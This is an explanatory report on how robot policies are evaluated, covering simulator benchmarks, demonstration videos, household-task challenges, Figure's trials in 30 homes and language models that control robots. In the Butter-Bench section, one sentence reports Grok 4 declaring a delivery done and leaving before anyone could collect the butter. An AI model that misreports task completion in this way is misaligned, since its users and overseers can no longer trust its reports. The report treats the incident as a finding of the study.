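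In 2024, Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues released SimplerEnv, an early benchmark that paired simulated tests with trials on real robots. Later projects adopted its MMRV metric. To make the simulated scenes look right, the team had to match backgrounds and textures to the real ones. *GSWorld* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of manual work, which makes it hard to add new scenes.

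### Good ranking and wrong success rates

*GSWorld* automates much of that work. The team takes about 100 photographs of an object, or 300 of a robot, and software turns them into a cloud of small coloured blobs that looks realistic from any angle. This technique is called 3D Gaussian splatting. A physics engine calculates how the objects move, and the blobs move with them.

Jiang and colleagues trained two kinds of policy, ACT and π0, on data from a real robot and tested each on the robot and in the simulator. ACT is a comparatively small policy that learns from a set of demonstrations, and π0 is a general vision-language-action model.

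| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a bottle on a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce on bread | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack two cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans on a rack | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 40.5% | 55% | 43.5% |

The published table gives ACT's simulated average as 41.0%, but its four entries average 40.5%.

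On the real robot, π0 was better at placing the bottle and pouring the sauce, ACT was better at stacking, and the two tied on the last task. The simulator ranked the better policy first on all three tasks that had one. Across the eight pairs of simulated and real scores, the Pearson correlation is 0.87.

The same results are poor forecasts of success rates. All eight simulated scores are lower than the real ones, by 6 to 20 points and by 10.5 on average. If the simulator were equally likely to err in either direction, all eight errors would be in the same direction only about once in 128 times, so the bias is probably real. The differences between the policies are less certain. Each real score comes from ten trials, with half credit for partial success, so a ten-point lead amounts to one extra success.

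Adding 10.5 points to every simulated score would reduce the average error on these results to about three points, although the forecast for π0 pouring sauce would still be 9.5 points too low. But the same correction would make forecasts worse for policies that had learned in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations from GSWorld, and after five rounds these averaged 75% in the simulator and 64% on the robot. Both groups of policies did better in the environment that had supplied their training data. Correcting a simulated score therefore requires knowing how the policy learned and having real trials of similar policies.

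### RoboArena as a yardstick

A single laboratory can't easily run enough real trials to check a simulator, so several benchmarks rely on RoboArena's results. Evaluators at seven universities all used the DROID setup, a standard robot arm and gripper with a particular set of cameras. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why.

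A common way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

Here θA and θB are the abilities of the two policies. A policy whose ability is 1 higher than its opponent's should win 73% of comparisons, and one whose ability is 2 higher should win 88%. The model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but RoboArena's tasks vary widely. Some are so easy or so hard that both policies get the same result. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of different kinds of task and for how well each policy suits them. Their program estimates all of these terms from the evaluators' choices.

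To check the method, the evaluators also ran the five remaining policies after each of the 612 paired comparisons, which produced the 4,284 trials. The ranking from the paired choices was close to the ranking from all the trials, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good result. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was less accurate. Comparing the two methods this way somewhat favours RoboArena, because its paired choices and the full set of trials come from the same tasks, but 17 tasks are a small sample for policies meant to work in many settings.

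RoboArena covers only one type of robot. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one of them, for instance because it moved more quickly or confidently. RoboArena's ability scores are also relative, so a policy can lead the ranking while failing at most tasks.

### Agreement on larger sets of tasks

The strongest published agreement between simulated and real results is for picking up objects. Kim and colleagues compared simulated scores with the results of 752 picking tasks from RoboArena and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing objects such as drawers and fridges were also positive, but they were based on fewer real trials and had wider error bars.

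Picking is an easy test. The simulator counts lifting an object by one centimetre as success, while the RoboArena scores include credit for partial success. Small design choices, such as the wording of instructions, can also change the size of a lead. π0 came within one point of its successor π0.5 when the instructions used verbs common in the policies' training data, but was 14 points behind with other wording.

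RoboLab has 120 tabletop tasks in which a robot must pick things up and place them as instructed. Yang and colleagues tested policies trained on real data, and the best, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of trials. Four of the policies also had RoboArena scores. They ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.68. Since RoboArena reports relative ability, the comparison can't show whether RoboLab's success rates are too high or too low.

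The four policies in the RoboArena comparison scored between 3.4% and 28.0% on RoboLab, but AMP1 now leads NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard with 86.0%, and the next system has 57.1%. NVIDIA lists no real-robot results for these two systems, which it classifies as agentic language models. The four policies were vision-language-action models. That these weaker policies ranked in the same order in both evaluations is little reason to expect AMP1, a different type of system, to succeed 86% of the time on a physical robot. RoboLab also has few tasks that depend on friction or careful control of force, and doesn't fully cover soft objects such as cloth, cables and bags.

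X Square Robot checked X2Real by running a single policy, trained only on real data, on eight tasks both in the simulator and on a robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for progress scores, which give credit for finished stages. For the five easier tasks alone, the correlation for success rates was 0.96. Because the check used only one policy, these figures show how well the simulator separates easy tasks from hard ones, but not whether it would rank different policies correctly.

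The company's recordings help explain the errors. When asked to put a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded every time on the real robot and 80% of the time in the simulator. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first attempt, while the simulated one kept missing it and needed ten tries in one recording. The success rates were fairly close only because the task allowed repeated attempts.

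On another task, putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. After a failed placement in the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold, and the policy had never learned to handle folded glasses. Small inaccuracies in a simulator may therefore barely affect the score on one task but ruin it on another, depending on what happens after the first mistake.

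### Simulators that learn from video

Some developers now replace the physics engine with a neural network that learns from recordings of a robot. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, collected about 600 short recordings for each task, which took one person around six hours. Their model takes the latest camera images and the robot's actions and predicts the next image. It can continue for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second. Developers don't have to specify friction or the shape of each object, so the method also works for ropes and piles of small pieces, which are hard to model in a physics engine.

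The team compared simulated and real results for four kinds of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting arrangements each. The correlations were strong, but on three of the four tasks the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator than on the robot. This error is the opposite of the one in GSWorld's table and more dangerous for a buyer, who would expect the robot to perform better than it does. One possible cause is that the model has learned what normally follows a grasping movement and sometimes shows the object rising when a real gripper would have missed it.

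The test conditions were also favourable. All the starting arrangements resembled those in the model's training data. The researchers also included half-trained versions of the policies, which widened the range of ability and made a high correlation easier to achieve. Wang and colleagues recommend the simulator for choosing promising policies when one is substantially better than another, which is a reasonable use of these results.

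### Dancing robots and the "blind gymnast"

Humanoid robots can run, dance and do martial arts, largely because they can practise the movements in simulation. A dancing robot mostly touches a flat floor with its feet, and its makers know the weight and length of every limb, so the simulation can be very similar to reality. The robot can also rehearse a routine in simulation far more often than would be practical on a physical machine. Clearing a table is harder to simulate because the robot has to touch objects of unknown weight, friction and stiffness, some of which bend or spill.

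Training in *GSWorld* by trial and error shows how much harder this is. A policy trained in the simulator succeeded in 30% of attempts to grasp and turn a real banana, and in 20% of attempts to move a spoon to a cutting board. Policies trained in an ordinary simulator with less realistic images succeeded in 0% and 5%. To measure the effect of the images, Jiang and colleagues left out most of the random variation that developers normally add to help policies cope with real conditions, so better results are probably possible.

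Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls the weakness behind impressive robot performances the "blind gymnast" problem, the Hindustan Times reports. A gymnast who has practised a routine enough could perform it blindfolded, but would crash into anything unexpected. Similarly, a robot can complete a rehearsed sequence perfectly and then fall over a kerb or fail to avoid a small child. A flawless dance is good evidence of strong motors and accurate balance, but little evidence of how the robot would behave on an ordinary pavement.

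Developers can prepare a robot for kerbs by adding random kerbs to the simulator, but they can't anticipate everything it will encounter. Some companies therefore use learned simulators to provide more varied surroundings. These simulators struggle with situations outside their own training data, so developers still have to collect recordings from real places and test their robots in unfamiliar homes.

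## From robot demonstrations to unfamiliar homes and workplaces

A trial on a physical robot has no simulation-to-real gap, but its result may still hold only for the room where it took place. Roboticists use "generalisation" to mean success with objects, places or tasks that were not part of a policy's training. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence called it the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. RoboArena tests generalisation in part by having evaluators arrange their own scenes. But most people form their impressions of robots from competitions and videos, which show robots doing things their makers have prepared them for.

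### Robot games and demonstration videos

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 2,000 robots entered the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. On the opening day, two of them ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds. Both times beat Usain Bolt's world record, though the robots then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. The previous year's fastest robot took more than 20 seconds.

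A robot's flawless dance or fast sprint is weak evidence of how well it would do housework. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI (2026) that people, Hausman included, are bad at judging progress in robotics. Hausman gave picking up a Coke can as an example of a task that is harder than it looks. Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thought some of the more mundane events at the games offered more insight into how robots will eventually help people.

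Videos of robots doing chores show work closer to what people want done, but they omit most of what a buyer needs to know. In January 2026, the American company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The robot performed 61 actions in four minutes without help, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* called this the longest and most complex task that a humanoid had completed autonomously. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company did not publish an error rate or the number of attempts it took to get the footage.

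The number of attempts matters in a sequence this long because a video of one success could look the same whether the robot succeeds often or rarely. If the robot had an independent 99% chance of completing each action, it would finish all 61 in about 54% of attempts. With a 95% chance per action, it would finish in about 4%, and the company would need about 23 attempts on average to film one success.

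An editor can also speed up slow footage, and the choice of objects and room can make a task easier. The robot in Figure's video handled plastic dishes, and Figure had trained it on data from the place where it would work. After a competitor asked about the plastic, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, posted a video with glassware.

Some robots in demonstrations are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, apparently under the control of human operators, according to Understanding AI. The Robot Report found that many competitors at the 2025 robot games also had an operator with a joystick or tablet. A teleoperated demonstration shows that the robot's body can do the job, but it provides no evidence about the policy.

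### Benjie Holson's fifteen tasks

Disappointed by the 2025 games, the roboticist Benjie Holson published his own competition that September, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He set 15 household tasks and demonstrated them himself. The rules excluded most of the usual tricks by requiring an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

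Holson chose the tasks by working out what the standard training method, learning from demonstration, could not do. A person teleoperates a robot through a short activity hundreds of times, and developers train a neural network to imitate the recordings. The operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists and has trouble doing more with its fingers than opening and closing them. The robot has no sense of touch, and Holson estimated its precision at one to three centimetres. It can still fold a towel, because it only needs to pinch and pull the cloth, and a camera can show whether the cloth lies flat. Holson therefore looked for chores that seemed to need force, touch, nimble fingers or precision, along with some that would get the robot wet.

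The table lists all 15 tasks and marks those that Physical Intelligence later completed.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door (done) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (done) | Turn a sock inside out (done) | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (done) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (done) | Open a lock with a key (done) |
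| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog waste bag (done) | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (done) | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper (done) | Wash a greasy pan (done) |

Holson later told Scientific American that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks in the first month or two, silver and gold tasks over the following six months, and the most difficult ones after a year or a year and a half. In his original post, he estimated that the dress shirt task was three to ten years away, because buttons are hard and a strong, nimble hand that fits inside a sleeve is hard to build.

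### Physical Intelligence's results

Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after the challenge. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11 tasks, and Understanding AI credits it with 10. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains the difference. Its robot completed 10 tasks and also peeled an orange with a metal tool, but the company did not count the orange because the rules forbid tools.

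The company fine-tuned a separate copy of its general policy, π0.6, for each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of data. For the sock task, it used 176 successful examples collected over about eight hours. On average, the resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts and made 72% of the progress needed to finish. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks.

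The company also fine-tuned a vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. That model never completed a task, and its average progress was 9%, so a few hours of examples could not replace the general robot training. This is evidence that training on many earlier tasks helps a model learn new ones, provided that someone supplies examples of the new task.

Nobody reported testing the sock policy on a wide range of socks and tables. Holson told Scientific American that a different sock, table or lighting might make it fail. The 52% is an estimate for tasks the robot had practised, so it can't be used to predict how well the robot would do in someone else's home.

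### Where Holson was wrong

Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and wiping windows to need force sensing, and handling keys and socks to need hands with many fingers. Physical Intelligence used cameras and simple pincer grippers for all four tasks. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson admitting he was wrong about both requirements, and about wet tasks needing a specially designed robot.

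The cameras sit on the robot's wrists, close enough to capture the rubber fingers bending when they press on something. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the images show the knife bending and squashing the bread. Holson now thinks policies can infer a good deal about force from such images, given enough demonstrations.

Some of Holson's other expectations held up. The company's gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, as he had feared, and could not peel an orange unaided. But he had designed the list to force roboticists to invent new techniques, and they completed most of it with existing ones. Completing the list is therefore poor evidence that robots have acquired a sense of touch or nimble fingers, even though he picked the tasks because they seemed to require both.

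Other companies have since improved on some of the results. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* describes a firm that did the orange, key and sock tasks up to 35% faster and with 30% fewer examples than Physical Intelligence.

In January 2026, Holson released a harder list, which includes hammering a nail, catching an egg without breaking it and making a bed. Two of the tasks, taking out a home's rubbish and cooking an egg sunny side up, test longer work, though neither takes a person more than five minutes. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any task on the list, whereas Physical Intelligence had completed two-thirds of the first list in half that time. Companies may have spent those months on other work, so the lack of announcements doesn't prove that the tasks are beyond them. The length of the tasks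 is probably one of the hardest parts. The memory of Physical Intelligence's latest model covered at most about 15 minutes of its own activity, with earlier observations compressed into text.

### A warehouse robot that needs training for each new item

A robot can be good enough for paid work and still generalise very little. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the company Galbot work in a pharmaceutical warehouse in China. It took boxes off a shelf one at a time and dropped them into a chute for delivery workers. It moved one box about every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour, and Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

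Whenever the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up, even though the place, shelf and movement stayed the same and only the box was new. A high success rate on the current stock would therefore be no reason to expect the robot to handle unfamiliar boxes.

Retraining is worth the effort where a robot picks the same items thousands of times. Understanding AI argues that conventional automation already does most of the jobs that justify so much effort on a single task. If that is right, how many more jobs robots can take on depends largely on how much they can do without retraining. This is hard in homes because no two have the same furniture or bedding.

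### Figure's trials in 30 homes

On 17 September, Adcock (2026) announced that Figure had rented 30 homes around San Francisco, where its robots were doing chores "without any new training". The robots ran on Helix 2.5, a model Figure had first trained on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour. People record their everyday activities for Index with a phone app or wearable cameras (Леви, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*).

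Figure fine-tuned this base model into three policies, using examples of three chores recorded outside the test homes. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the trials in advance and checked that none appeared in the examples. Each policy then stayed fixed across all 30 homes. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), unfinished work earned nothing, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

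For comparison, Figure trained a second set of policies on the same examples but without Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's post, gives the counts:

| Chore | Required for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket, within three minutes each | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
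| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, within one minute each | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | Pillows and duvet in place and the duvet smooth, within one minute per pillow and side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, but the counts work out at 8.3%.

The robot succeeded with single objects much more often than 56% of the time. If each toy were an independent attempt, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 or so would require a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives 89% per towel. A household might not mind picking up one toy the robot missed, but it would be less tolerant of a broken lamp.

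Figure changed nothing else between the policies, so the recordings of people fairly clearly caused the large improvement. But the policies used for comparison were a weak baseline, because they started from random weights and learned only from examples of the chore. Figure's earlier Helix 02 model started from a model already trained on images and text, as did the version that Physical Intelligence used for comparison. Testing a Helix policy built that way in the same homes would have shown how much Index adds to the usual method.

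The two columns also don't show how much the unfamiliar homes lowered the success rate. Measuring that would require testing the same policy in places where it had trained. In Figure's closest comparison, Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and succeeded as often in the new homes as a Helix 02 policy did in the place where it had trained. This is encouraging, but the two models differ in more than their training locations.

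Figure chose the homes, all in one region, and ran the trials itself. In 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), the reporter Li Yuan remarks that the homes still look rather like 30 well-lit show flats, though the robot succeeded at least once in each. If Figure spread the 420 trials evenly, it ran about 14 in each home, on the same sofa and bed. The 420 trials are therefore less informative than one trial in each of 420 homes would be.

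The company published about four hours of footage, far more than a typical demonstration. In one clip, a person hands the robot the basket for the toys, and the robot misses the last item on its first grasp, then tries again from another angle. The robot takes more than five minutes to handle four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so the footage is almost certainly a selection, which makes the published counts better evidence than the video.

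Two competitors criticised the results. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday Robotics reported that its own robot folded single garments successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's four towels. However, the robots and the items were different, and Figure's robot also had to put each towel in a basket.

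Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, went further and argued that the figures prove imitation learning doesn't generalise. By Ensslen's definition, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place. A robot that failed 44% of the time both in its own laboratory and elsewhere would not meet that standard, even though moving it had not made it less reliable. Zhao's objection is stronger, because Zhao accepts that skill carried over to the new homes but questions whether there was enough of it to be useful. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

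### Fast progress on set tasks and slow progress on new ones

Physical Intelligence and Figure both expect more data to help robots work on new tasks and in new places. Physical Intelligence argues that a stronger general model needs fewer examples of each new chore. Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and found that errors in predicting the robot's next actions fell with each doubling. Using the smaller models, it forecast the largest model's error to within 0.54% of the total change. But these results measure prediction errors on recorded data. Figure has not published similar results for completed chores, so a buyer can't estimate how many more doublings would raise the completion rate from 56% to 95%.

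Understanding AI expects slower progress, with the remaining problems taking many years, perhaps decades. It bases this view on the effort each new skill requires, the short length of current tasks and the Galbot robot's trouble with new boxes. Figure's trials came shortly after the article and weaken part of its argument. A policy can now handle new rooms and new towels more than half the time. In September it also made beds, a chore on Holson's January list, though in a simple version with two pillows and a duvet.

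New chores are a harder test, and the evidence on them is more limited. Figure's robots had practised all three of their chores. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a model called π0.7, describing it as "a step-change in generalization". The Rundown Robotics reported that the model operated an air fryer on which it had effectively never trained, and that it cooked a sweet potato while a person coached it aloud. The company presented this as an early-stage result.

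Holson agrees with parts of both views. He called the speed of Physical Intelligence's success "wild", and it led him to cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He also thinks each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data. If one policy needs eight hours of sock examples, a policy that copes with somewhat more variety would need 80 hours, or two working weeks, and the step after that would need 800. Recordings of people may make this data cheaper to collect, since nobody has to operate a robot.

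## Whether progress in language models carries over to robots

Robots might need fewer demonstrations if they could use what language models have already learned. A model trained on text and pictures can describe what an air fryer is for and where the food goes, so a robot built on it might not need hundreds of demonstrations to use one. Progress has sometimes been quick. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence said that language models could solve gold-medal mathematics problems but could not write the answer with a pencil. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was drawing with a pencil held in a simulated five-fingered hand.

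### Two ways to connect a language model to a robot

The older way to use a language model in a robot is as a planner. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google's SayCan system of April 2022 used one to break down jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag and going to the spill. A separate controller then produced the movements for each step. Companies still build robots this way. Epoch AI notes that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for the reasoning parts of a task, and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future planner for Tesla's Optimus.

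The newer way is the vision-language-action model, which does everything in one network. Google built the first, RT-2, in 2023 by training an existing model of images and text on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A simple version, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, works like this:

1. A vision encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, and the instruction becomes a second list.
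2. The language model processes both lists along with one extra item, the action token.
3. A small added network turns the model's output for that token into the next few movements of the gripper.
4. In training, a program compares these movements with a recorded demonstration and adjusts the whole network to shrink the difference.

These models have to be small because a robot can't wait long for its next command. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and issued one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. The largest vision-language-action models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while outside estimates for GPT-6 Astra are in the trillions. A better chatbot therefore doesn't automatically lead to a better robot policy, because the policy has to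 start from a much smaller model.

### The chaining argument

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that existing AI can already handle planning, and will be able to chain dexterous acts into complex tasks once robots can perform those acts reliably. Gajewski expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Theophile Gervet, the president of Genesis AI, similarly told Understanding AI that robotics companies should build skills that take five to ten minutes to perform and leave long-term planning to the general AI companies.

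The argument holds only if short skills become reliable, language models are good enough at planning physical work, and the planner and controller can exchange the information each needs.

Reliability depends partly on the planner. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If it never checks its work, it will finish 36% of jobs. If a planner detects every failure and has the robot try once more, the robot will finish 95%. If the planner detects only 77% of failures, the robot will finish about 76%. (The best AI judge in the trial that Li and colleagues cited had a balanced accuracy of 0.77.) These figures assume that the robot can retry any failed step, but it can't if, for example, it has dropped and broken a glass.

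Understanding AI objects to the division itself. People often learn something during one step that changes the whole plan, and two separate models may not adapt the way a person would. The newsletter Second Thoughts gives a stuck bolt as an example of a surprise that calls for a new plan. A mechanic can feel whether the bolt is rusted in place or its head is slipping, and the two problems need different tools. If the controller reports only "failed", the planner lacks the information to choose the right one.

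Some divisions between planner and controller work well. Nearly every robot arm has software that takes a position for the gripper and calculates the joint angles that will put it there. The disagreement is about whether a division can also work at a much higher level, where the planner issues an instruction such as "loosen the bolt" and leaves the rest to the controller.

### Vision-language scores and robot policies

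If general ability carried over directly, vision-language models with higher benchmark scores would make better robot policies. Zhang and colleagues tested this by converting nine open models into policies with the same added network and the same training. They ran the policies in three simulated benchmarks. Calvin counts how many of five consecutive tasks a policy completes, and the other two give success rates. These are five of the nine:

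| Starting model | Parameters in the policy | Calvin (out of 5) | Simpler | Libero-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

Models that were better at answering questions about images did better on Calvin. Scores on the other two benchmarks had no apparent relationship to this ability. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on Simpler.

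Kosmos-2's lead on Simpler comes from one of the four tasks, stacking a cube, where it succeeded in 29% of trials and every Qwen model scored zero. On the other three tasks, Qwen3VL-8B averaged 78% and Kosmos-2 averaged 71%. Each policy had only 96 trials on Simpler, so a gap of ten points could be due to chance. The researchers also had to estimate the general ability of Kosmos and PaliGemma from different tests than they used for Qwen. Nine models are enough to show that better models don't always make better policies, but not that general ability never matters.

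Training on images and text did help, since policies that started from random weights performed very poorly on Calvin and Simpler. But extra training on questions about robot scenes, such as judging distances or pointing to objects, did not improve the policies, even when it greatly improved the model's answers.

The weak point seems to be vision. When Zhang and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed during robot training, one Qwen policy's score on the Simpler benchmark fell from 46.8% to 25.5%. In another experiment, they first trained a model to predict a real robot's recorded movements from photographs. The later score with a fixed encoder rose from 27.6% to 45.7% if the encoder could change during this first step, but barely moved if it couldn't. Because the photographs were real, the unfamiliar look of simulated images can't be the whole explanation. An encoder trained to describe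 pictures apparently discards details needed to control a gripper.

The study used no physical robots, and its largest model was far smaller than the leading language models. The study is therefore better evidence about today's vision-language-action models than about Astra.

### Butter-Bench

The chaining argument depends on language models already being able to plan household work. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning separately by using a robot so simple that it hardly needed a controller. The robot was a wheeled base, much like a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera and a map. The language model chose from commands such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message.

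The test had six tasks, all part of delivering butter, and each model tried each one five times. One task was to work out which of several packages contained the butter, with a "keep refrigerated" label as a clue. In another, the person receiving the butter had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Three people also operated the robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

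The people averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%. No model detected that the person had moved. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on planning a route in short stages, but the researchers attributed this to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner.

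Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training for robots, scored 27%. These results aren't enough to support Sharrock and colleagues' conclusion that such training doesn't improve performance on their benchmark. The scores amount to 12 and 8 successes in 30 attempts each, and Google hasn't said whether the robot version was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on the smaller Flash model.

Poor manipulation doesn't explain failures of this kind. In October 2025, language models were not good enough to run even an armless robot around an office, whatever controller they had. Navigation has since improved. In a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, all nine models earned full marks for steering a simulated humanoid through a warehouse, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Nobody in that test was waiting for a delivery, so it doesn't show whether the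 models have become better at taking people into account.

### A language model supervising a robot policy

In Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models controlled robots by setting motor forces, writing programs, training new policies or supervising existing ones. The results depended as much on the robot and how the model was connected to it as on the model itself.

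On LIBERO's simulated kitchen tasks, the models first moved the gripper themselves, using camera images and force-sensor readings, and succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. The researchers then gave the models a cursor that they could place on the image to learn what was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The model could evidently work out what to do with objects such as the plate and the stove, but had trouble judging where they were.

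Next, the language models supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model trained for such tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Success rates were well above those for direct control, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, whose success rate Understanding Robots puts at 86%. Mythos Preview, the strongest model at direct control, was a worse supervisor than the older Claude Opus 4.6 because it overruled good movements too often.

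On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview completed a fair share, and a few other models managed some. A general model therefore helped with tasks beyond the robot's training but hindered it on tasks it had been trained for. To be useful in a home, a supervisor would have to recognise which kind of task it faced. Newer Claude models were better at this than older ones, which followed MolmoAct's advice about as often when it was bad as when it was good.

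### Recombining learned skills in π0.7

Physical Intelligence has tried to make the controller itself better at following instructions. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a model whose training examples can include, besides the task's name, instructions for each small step, notes on how fast and how well the robot performed, and a picture of how the scene should look when the step is finished. When the robot is in use, another model can generate these pictures.

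The company's main claim is that the model shows "compositional generalization", meaning that it combines parts of learned skills to do something new. Given only the instruction to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After the company trained a separate planner on those spoken instructions, the robot could do the task by itself without any new teleoperated examples.

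This experiment is the best support for the chaining argument among vision-language-action models. Language instructions alone got useful new behaviour from the controller, and a planner could learn to give them. But the planner had to learn them from a person who had watched this robot struggle with this air fryer, so the experiment doesn't show that an off-the-shelf language model would have given equally good instructions.

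The task was also not entirely new. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from another robot arm. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says these data may explain the result. They probably explain part of it, although closing the basket is a small part of loading a sweet potato.

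The laundry result is harder to explain away. π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The arms were much larger than those in its folding examples, so copying the same movements wouldn't have worked. Its success rate matched that of experienced human operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on robots but were folding with those arms for the first time. The skill transferred between robots, but the model had learned it from robot data.

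### GPT-6 Astra with a robot arm

The Hindustan Times reported that Astra, connected to a robot arm, could teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding Robots traces the story to a Twitter post by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. Simonian gave the model an arm, brushes and a picture to copy, and it produced the impressive version after five iterations. The arm cost about $150, according to Huxiu, and the model watched its progress through a camera. The post is a demonstration by an employee of the company that makes the model, and it includes no success rate.

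Soon afterwards, Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found that Astra put a block in a bowl in 95% of attempts (19 out of 20, according to Huxiu), compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in just 2 of 20 attempts, although in ARC Prize's puzzle games it had kept precise notes on where objects were and how they interacted.

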